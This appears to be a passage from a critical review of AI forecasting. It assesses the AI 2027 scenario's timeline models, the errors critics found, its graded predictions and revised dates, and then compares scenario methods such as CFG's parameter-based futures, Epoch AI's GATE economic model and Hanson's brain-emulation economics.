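*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), combined forecasting models with a detailed story whose dates readers could soon check. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published it on 3 April 2025, five years after Cotra's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had been a researcher at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style.

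The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its models make its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. In March 2027 its AI outperforms its best programmers, and by the end of that year its systems surpass people at every task. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

### The story came before the models

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, mainly because of an argument Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurkovic, which became one of the published models.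 The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications. So the models served to check whether 2027 was still plausible, not to produce the date.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that the story showed roughly their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. After Lifland revised the models in May 2025, the medians were 2029 and 2030, but the chance of AI of this kind by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25 to 40 per cent. The full story was much less likely than that, because it adds many other events. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true.

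In a box at the end of the 2026 section, Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote that their forecast up to that point is "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and the team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than described.

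### Measured, extrapolated and judged

The model behind the date predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents per human research engineer on 5 per cent of its compute. The table sorts the main premises by their support.

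| Premise | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2025, the best AI had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes. | Measured | METR's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| The horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. | Extrapolated | A compromise between METR's 7 months since 2019, its 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on another coding test |
| OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸ operations. | Extrapolated | Growth in compute |
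| Each doubling may take 10 per cent less time than the last. | Judged | Two arguments and a few data points |
| A superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) or 10 working years (Lifland). | Judged | Intuition about how far METR's tasks differ from real work |
| A superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 5.5 times (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) as fast. | Judged | The team's estimates for a technology that does not exist |
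| No catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption occurs. | Stipulated | None needed, because the forecast is conditional on it |

The extrapolated doubling time has held up well. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The premises based on judgment are much less certain. Lifland's 80 per cent range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years, because he suspected that METR's test tasks might be far easier than real work of the same length.

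Lifland put more weight on a second model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, and adds the time AI needs to overcome each remaining difficulty, such as large codebases or vague instructions. For the difficulty of working without outside feedback, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges and got 0.8 to 45 months. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch put their own numbers into the model. Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. They all had the same measurements, so the five-year spread comes from differences in judgement.

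*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this method has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply there accepts the warning but argues that, with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. The model adds time for unknown gaps, 5.5 months in Lifland's version and 14.7 in FutureSearch's, but nobody can check these figures in advance.

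### Doublings that keep getting shorter

For the time horizon itself, Lifland and Jurkovic considered three curves. They gave a 45 to 50 per cent chance to a constant doubling time and 10 per cent to one that grows. The remaining 40 to 45 per cent went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

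months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, ten times the length of the first one. If the doublings start in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however short it was at the start. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's threshold of ten working years from three starting points, before the model's other adjustments.

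| Horizon in March 2025 | Months needed if the doubling time is constant | Months needed if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

The starting horizon is the only measured number in the calculation, and it has little effect on the superexponential branch of the forecast. On that curve, an AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, too short to do anything useful, would reach the threshold only eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of threshold also has little effect. Replacing Lifland's ten years with Jurkovic's month and a half brings the date forward by about eight months on this curve, compared with 28 months when the doubling time is constant.

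The date depends instead on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, AI would need 51 months to reach a ten-year time horizon. At 15 per cent, it would need 28 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, gives 21 to 74 months at their rate of 10 per cent.

The AI 2027 forecasters had two main reasons to expect shorter doublings. The first was that METR's estimate of the doubling time was half as long for the period since 2024 as for the period since 2019, though the more recent estimate rested on few data points. The second was that they thought moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but they were unsure whether this holds for AI. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do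 massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave a more specific reason. An AI system that keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes can work on a task indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling gets easier. This argument covers software tasks whose results are easy to check. On many other tasks, Redwood Research says, AI has weak judgement and fails to recognise its errors, so the argument may not extend to all of AI research.

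Taken literally, the curve also implies that, near the end, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. This part of the model leaves out AI's help with research, so this growth would have to happen at the ordinary pace of work, and five weeks is hardly long enough to train a new model. Lifland argues that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because it requires few new skills. He may be right about the skills, but that only suggests that later increases should take somewhat less time and doesn't support any particular rate.

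### titotal's critique

The most thorough examination of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It covers the code as well as the text, and Lifland read a draft for factual errors.

The critique begins with the choice of curve. To show that METR's 11 data points did little to settle that choice, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, the superexponential curve and a gentler one that also bends upwards. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon and the gentler one a horizon of a few months. The fitted superexponential curve had an initial doubling time of about 4.6 months, which shortened by 8.4 per cent with each doubling. These values are close to the team's own. Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though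 he found the gentler curve less plausible.

Another complaint was that the simulations left out uncertainty. Every simulation used a starting value of exactly 15 minutes and, on the superexponential branch, a rate of exactly 10 per cent. Fixing the starting value does little harm on that branch, as the table shows, but fixing the rate is a serious flaw because the date depends so much on it. Lifland gave the rate a range in his May 2025 revision. This moved his median by only one month, because a range around the same middle value mainly changes the spread of the dates.

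The model fit the past worse than either fitted curve suggests, because the simulation adds a second source of acceleration, AI's help with research. This speeds up progress on every branch, including the one labelled "exponential". titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

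In December 2025 the team acknowledged a bug in the same formula. The code should have interpolated the extra speed that AI provides (the multiplier minus one), but it interpolated the whole multiplier. If AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 today and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the halfway value should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this changed the model's median by about nine months. The bug also explains the strange result for the past. The multiplier should approach 1 as one goes back in time, but the faulty formula takes it below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. Comparing the model with the years before 2025 would have exposed the error before publication.

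The graph that most readers saw showed a curve of time horizons. The caption gave a 15 per cent reduction in difficulty for each doubling, but the model used 10 per cent. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, 15 per cent would make the horizon infinite in September 2027 instead of December 2028. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly. More seriously, the curve did not come from the model. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Alexander had called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo had posted new results next to it as weak evidence that the forecast was on course. When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it did not represent them.

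The criticism of the second model concerned its first step, which estimates when AI would match the best people. The text describes doing this by fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used that fit, and each forecaster entered a range of dates directly. Lifland replied that the fit had informed the dates and that forecasters should be free to adjust a calculation. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but readers could easily have thought that the dates came from data. titotal objected that the team had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 for the scores, and showed that an unconstrained fit put the ceiling near the latest score, about 0.6. Lifland has the better argument on this point, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and the ceiling therefore cannot be as low as 0.6.

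Finally, titotal drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Plausible arguments about which data points to trust could support each one, yet their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, thanked the critic and awarded a 500-dollar bounty for the errors. He conceded the problem with the graph and agreed that the RE-Bench step perhaps did not belong in the model. He also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, since the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it counted against such growth. But he still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He said his model gave them a chance of more than 10 per cent by the end of that year even without any built-in shortening of the doubling times.

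The two also disagreed about whether the team should have published the model in that state. Lifland called it the "least bad" model of its kind and invited others to do better. He thought publishing it showed where the team's dates came from and gave others something to correct. titotal, who had seen people base life decisions on the model, accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to attaching one to a gripping story, presenting it as rigorous research and promoting it on podcasts. titotal declined to offer an alternative and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

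Publishing the code clearly helped, because nobody could have found these errors in a bare statement that the median was 2028. The presentation is harder to defend, because a reader of the graphs could easily think that the forecast followed from measured trends, when it was the judgment of experienced forecasters accompanied by a calculation consistent with it. At the time, Lifland hesitated to add a prominent warning, fearing that people would dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025 the team added one, which says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

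### Grading the first year

The story contains many numbers, so the team could compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast the world had moved relative to the story for each number. A value of 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Quantity | In the story or its model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
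| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | A typical simulation with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
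| The same horizon | The curve in the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story had started |

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench. The best score was 72 per cent when the scenario was published, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Compute was mostly on pace, although probably no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which dates from February 2025. Research speed-up was behind pace mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

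The faulty graph mattered because it changed the result for the time horizon. AI was slightly ahead of the model's schedule, but its progress was a third slower than the curve in the graph that the team had shared with the public. The model is the fairer standard for judging the forecast, but many readers had only seen the graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, they averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. To their credit, they chose the less flattering method, although they were grading their own work.

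They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace as well. As predicted, AI agents helped programmers but struggled to find wide use as personal assistants. But some predictions were easy. For instance, the description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. The race was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain leads by three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at two months at most.

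### The second grading and later evidence

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent, and summarised it as about 75 per cent. The team had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that produced the worst miss. This may explain part of the increase, and it means the two grades are not directly comparable. The new grade is more useful for judging the pace in 2026, and the earlier one for judging the forecast as a whole.

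The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate than the one before it. In the story, China begins to nationalise its AI research and pool its computing power, but the team saw no sign of this. The American companies had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the team had chosen. Predictions about technology were more accurate than those about governments and public opinion, for which the team had no trend lines to extend.

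Evidence published since then is mixed. Naam compared the scenario's original curve with real tasks at OpenAI and Google and estimated that it was more than 100 times too high, which is far worse than any grade based on METR's tests. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more favourable to the scenario. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold acceleration there to AI, which would mean that AI sped up progress there roughly 1.7-fold. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but algorithms account for only about half of all progress, so the overall figure is about 1.45. The scenario may therefore not have exaggerated the effect of AI on research, though METR's estimate is very uncertain.

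### How the dates moved

The team's forecasts changed more than the gradings did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
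|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median fell before publication partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI did better on RE-Bench than he expected. It rose again in July 2025 because of the corrected model and a METR trial. In the corrected model, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research had by itself added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon version. In the trial, experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. Kokotajlo gives less specific reasons, such as a conversation with another forecaster and a sense that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

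Some newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back a prediction of 2027. As Lifland and colleagues complain, these reports compared his old mode (the single most likely year) with his new median. His median had still moved by two to three years in the nine months since publication, which is a large change.

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a successor, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that a company would lay off all its software engineers before giving it up. The model estimates how effective compute will grow and how much of it an automated coder needs. At first, METR's time horizons determined the second estimate, so the forecast still depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One user who turned off that assumption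 reported that the model then did not predict an automated coder until 2042.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved away from this premise. It conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. Its model now combines time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies), and gives the most weight to uplift.

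In the simplest version of the uplift method, the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR study, is 1.04, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. With the other inputs unchanged, those figures give dates of about spring 2030 and autumn 2027. The level required for an automated coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizons, but the current level is much less certain.

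Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since he chose the inputs to all three. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased without noticing. In August, the team's dates moved slightly earlier overall. The team also now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Until then, the members had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for such delays.

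### What early grades can show about later steps

Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly tests premises that were already well supported, such as growth in compute, revenue and time horizons. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect steady progress would have made similar predictions for those years, so a good grade hardly helps to decide between the two views. For example, a reader might give an explosion a probability of 0.3, and think early trends would match the scenario this well with a probability of 0.8 if an explosion is coming and 0.7 if it is not. A good grade should then raise the reader's probability of an explosion only to 0.33.

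Early grades are better evidence about timing. If compute and time horizons had stopped growing in 2025, the events of 2027 would have been much less likely to happen on schedule. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to adjust the later dates: because progress had run at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, they stretched the whole story and moved its final year to the period from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that whatever slowed the early steps will slow the later ones by the same proportion, but the later steps depend on other things, such as the returns to research and the supply of chips for experiments. The team thinks 2027 could go five times faster or slower than in the scenario, so the last stage could take anything from ten weeks to five years. That uncertainty is much larger than the effect of changing the grade from 65 to 75 per cent.

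The premises about the goals of advanced AI, and about whether people can control it, have been tested even less. The scenario's ending depends largely on them, but revenue figures and coding scores provide no evidence for or against them.

Of everything the team has graded, research uplift comes closest to testing the feedback loop, because it measures the loop's first round. It is also among the hardest to measure, with estimates ranging from 1.04 to 4. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

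## How are social and material conditions built into AI scenarios?

AI 2027 did better on computing power and revenue, where it had trends to extend, than on governments and public opinion, where it had none. Most academic papers on losing control of AI leave such conditions out. Authors who include them can rarely extend a trend, so they need another way to decide what politics, markets and supply chains will be like. Some write scenarios of society separately from scenarios of AI and then combine them. Others build a set of scenarios from a list of drivers, model the whole economy with equations, or use ordinary social science to study a single imagined technology. All of them must also assume how quickly people will adopt AI once it works, one of the most disputed premises in the field.

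### An atomic bomb in the early 1930s

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) begins with a thought experiment in which the physics was ready early enough for countries to build atomic bombs in the early 1930s. The weapon would have arrived during the Great Depression, as extremist movements grew, Japan pursued an empire in Asia and the League of Nations failed to stop aggression. In the real history, Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office turned down his offer of it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, near the end of a world war.

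Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know what would have followed. Countries might have used the bomb in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented a larger one. They are confident only that the history of the century would have looked drastically different. If so, a scenario of a technology also needs a scenario of the world it arrives in, and the date of arrival matters as much as the technology's abilities. They call their method for AI the "dual approach". It has four steps:

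1. Choose a context, which can be anything from the whole world to a small group, and write several different scenarios of its future.
2. Write several scenarios of how AI might develop.
3. "Inject" the AI scenarios into the context scenarios and work out what would happen in each combination.
4. Check that each combination is plausible and consistent, including the way AI and its context affect each other.

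The worked example concerns universities. The technology is AI that sorts research into related groups without labelled examples, and could therefore spot links between distant fields. The context is whether universities push for research across disciplines. The technology may be present or absent, and so may the push, which gives four futures. If universities want such research and have the AI, collaboration speeds up, with a risk that people rely too much on the AI's suggestions. If they have the AI but keep their departments apart, hardly anyone uses it. If they want collaboration but lack the AI, progress is slower. If they have neither the AI nor the interest in collaboration, little changes.

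Virmajoki and Laakkonen strengthen the example with a real case, in which a university moved internal funds to research platforms that several departments had to share. This had caused tensions over money, the division of labour and publications. AI could suggest how to divide the funds or which researchers to put together, but it could not create more money or change a career system that rewards work within one discipline. A scenario that considered only the technology would have missed both limits.

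### What disciplines the choice of contexts?

In their dual approach, Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend no particular method for writing the contexts. A scenario writer may question experts in rounds, scan for early signs of change or use another method, provided that the scenarios differ. The result must be plausible and consistent and cover the most important uncertainties, but an enormous number of contexts meet these criteria.

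In the atomic example, hindsight removes most of this freedom, because we know that the 1930s brought a depression and dictatorships, and that these mattered. Someone in 1920 planning for a bomb would have known neither. They might have written plausible, consistent contexts about the future of the British Empire or the price of coal, and left out the ones that mattered. People writing AI scenarios likewise don't know which conditions will arise or which will matter.

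Writing the two sets separately can also hide how much one depends on the other. The war was the reason for building the bomb. Einstein's letter of August 1939 warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be exploring such a weapon, and the American effort grew out of that warning. Anyone who moves the bomb to 1932 has to explain who would have paid for it in a depression, with no war under way. By the chain rule, an author needs the probability of an AI scenario given a certain society, and can't assume that every AI scenario fits every society equally well. The problem grows with time, because a scenario of society fifteen years from now already includes the effects of AI over the first fourteen.

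The assumptions about AI need to be chosen carefully too. In a summary table, Virmajoki and Laakkonen pair the first five years with "incremental AI improvements" and reactive policy. Within two years of their preprint, the best models' time horizons had risen from under two hours to about twelve hours on METR's tests, though these are noisy. The table also gives only one AI scenario for each period, although they advise using several. An author could make the method more rigorous by requiring evidence for both the AI developments and the social contexts, for instance by basing the contexts on how often recessions happen or how governments have regulated new technologies.

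### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank known as CFG, chose its conditions more systematically for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. Its researchers studied earlier scenario projects, including Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use. For evidence on AI they drew on sources such as Epoch AI, Stanford University's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report. They then built the scenarios as follows:

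1. They listed 25 parameters that could change an important policy, investment or research decision. (The published lists contain 22.)
2. They kept nine that seemed independent of one another, leaving out those that were mainly causes or mainly effects of the rest.
3. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.
4. They discarded combinations that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions.
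5. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with outside experts.

Two of the nine questions concern capability. One asks whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps, and the other whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Two more are about safety: whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers know how to give AI systems their own goals even when people can no longer check the systems' work. The other five cover competition and politics:

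- whether the United States leads China by less than a year;
- whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others;
- whether anyone has published the weights (the learned numbers) of a very large model;
- whether both governments have launched huge rival projects;
- whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed on binding limits.

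At step 2, CFG excluded most material conditions and many social ones from its core parameters. It classed chip shortages, a global recession, a public backlash and the loss of Taiwanese chips as causes that work through the nine core parameters, and job losses and the spread of AI use as effects of those parameters. CFG had a practical reason to limit the number of parameters, because 22 yes-or-no questions would give more than four million combinations. The excluded conditions reappear in the storylines. In "Hot War", for example, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply chain and slows the growth of computing power. But no two CFG scenarios differ only in whether a recession occurs.

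CFG describes four kinds of combination that it removed. Taken literally, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so the team still had to reduce those combinations to about ten by judgement. One rule excludes worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone and the American lead over China is less than a year, unless an international agreement exists. A Chinese developer with a year's lead would satisfy both conditions, though they sound contradictory. The rule therefore excludes a clear Chinese lead, and CFG gives no argument for excluding it.

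CFG also chose scenarios for their relevance. It left out worlds with powerful published models but no large-scale misuse, and says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also deliberately gives no likelihoods. A future's absence from the set is therefore not evidence that it is improbable, and the share of storylines that end badly is not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome.

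The experts came from universities, civil society and government, and CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after the experts described a long, stable rivalry as another possibility, CFG wrote both endings. The group also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027, Tom Davidson, who modelled AI takeoff, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. CFG used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper bound for most of its own. Because of this overlap, agreement between CFG's scenarios and AI 2027 is hardly independent support.

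CFG's figures for computing power combine measured and assumed inputs. They start from an estimate that training xAI's Grok 3 model took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The ceiling is Epoch AI's estimate that electricity, chip factories and data will probably allow 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Reaching that ceiling in six years requires growth of about 2.5-fold a year. CFG's slowest storyline starts at that rate and its fastest at 3.5-fold, and growth then slows in all of them. CFG chose these rates to match the stories, so the graphs illustrate the scenarios but are not evidence for them.

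### An economy in equations

Every condition in a model needs a number. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links computation, automation and economic growth in a loop. Investment in chips and research increases the effective compute available for AI, which lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and run in larger numbers. Their work, together with human labour and capital, produces output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

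Epoch AI documents where each number comes from, so it is possible to sort the main inputs by their support.

| Input | Default value | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output and workforce | About $105 trillion and 3.6 billion people | World Bank figures | Measured |
| Operations per dollar of chips | 10¹⁸ a year | Speed and price of Nvidia's H100 chip | Measured |
| Time needed to expand chip production | 2 years | 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 | Measured for chip factories in general |
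| Extra cost of expanding faster | Much steeper than for ordinary capital | The complexity of the supply chain | Judged |
| Return to extra software research | Small | Mainly the development of the chess program Stockfish | Borrowed |
| How far one task can replace another | −0.65 | Studies of the economy as a whole | Borrowed |
| Share of tasks that AI can already do | 10 per cent | Spending on chips and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 | Inferred |
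| Effective compute needed to automate all tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ operations | Cotra's biological anchors | Theory alone |

GATE's measured inputs describe the economy and the chip industry as they are, but the inputs that determine how AI transforms them come from other domains or from theory. One of these is the amount of compute needed for full automation. It is also the disputed core of Cotra's report, so the same dispute applies to GATE. Epoch AI allows it to range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as in the updated version of Davidson's model, the two ends of this range put full automation almost eight years apart.

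GATE also assumes that AI can do any task once it has enough computation, without needing robots or other equipment. Epoch AI reports that the world could automate most tasks within two decades even on conservative assumptions. Because the model assumes that this automation is possible, the result is only an estimate of when it would happen.

The number for replacing one task with another, written ρ (rho), determines how far the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Economists call such bottlenecks Baumol effects. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks, while the amount of human labour on each remaining task stays the same. The economy's combined labour input then grows by a factor of:

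(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 6-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 60 per cent | 98-fold | 4.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 90 per cent | 100,000-fold | 35-fold | 1.6-fold |

All three values lie within the range that Epoch AI allows. At the lowest value, an economy that has automated nine tenths of its tasks gains only 60 per cent in labour input. GATE's default runs soften the bottleneck because they let displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who had worked on the model, were surprised to find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that even much tighter bottlenecks typically did not prevent a large acceleration in growth.

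### When the model met the investment figures

With its default inputs, GATE projects that world output will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, compared with about 3 per cent a year recently. The figure astonished the hosts of a podcast episode about the paper, according to the episode's notes, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. They recommend using the model for qualitative lessons, such as that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks.

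To make the results less extreme, Epoch AI added three optional constraints. Investors can be unsure how much AI will be able to automate, developers can fail to capture the full value of their research, and displaced workers can be unable to move to other tasks. With all three switched on, output still grows by 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

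In the GATE model, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is 25 trillion dollars, close to a quarter of world output. Major AI firms spent less than a hundredth of that in 2024, roughly 200 billion dollars by Epoch AI's own loose estimate. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for the year, up 77 per cent from 2025. Even if all of it went to AI, that would be about 3 per cent of the model's figure.

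Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap between AI investment in GATE and actual spending. AI companies may expect regulation or special taxes, the cost of automating physical work is uncertain, investors may be too attached to the way things are, or the model may be wrong. They conclude that the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems better evidence against one of GATE's social premises, that a single planner decides all investment for the good of a typical household. By default, this planner also knows in advance how much automation each amount of computation will bring. Real investors know much less, compete with one another and keep only part of the benefit. Adding uncertainty about automation and a difference between private and social returns lowers the model's initial investment from 24 to 15 per cent of world output. That removes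 more than a third of the excess over actual spending, but the model's figure is still many times what companies spend.

Sceptics point out that GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy, the need for robots and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers find it too cautious, since it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI and cannot represent software that rapidly improves itself without much economic growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude from these criticisms that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will come or that it is impossible. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is roughly right, though, because one set of omissions may matter far more than the other. GATE is still useful for locating the disagreement, because someone who rejects its results can name the input they would change and see whether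 changing it is enough to alter those results.

### One strange premise and ordinary economics

GATE applies standard growth theory to a technology that does not exist. The economist Robin Hanson had done something similar, without a computer model, in *The Age of Em* (2016). His technology is the brain emulation, or "em". In his scenario, engineers scan a human brain in fine detail, model its cells, and run the model on a computer, where it thinks and works much as the original person did. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, then asks what accepted physics, engineering and economics imply about such a world.

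In the best-known result, if anyone can copy a skilled worker cheaply, the supply of workers grows until their pay falls close to the cost of the computers that run them. Most ems are then copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Each step uses ordinary reasoning about supply and demand, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole scenario. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, argued that the builders of ems would select for docility and treat them as slaves, which would make their society very different from the one Hanson describes.

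On the ladder of support, the social science is a borrowed measurement, because economists tested it on people, who cannot copy themselves. The technology is a bare stipulation, and AI has so far developed differently. Companies have built increasingly capable AI by training neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Chapters that depend on ems having human minds, friendships and habits have lost much of their relevance as forecasts. The argument about wages holds up better because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy. Potlogea and Ho identify almost the same mechanism as the main source of explosive growth in GATE, where AI labour can expand much faster than the human workforce.

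### AI as a normal technology

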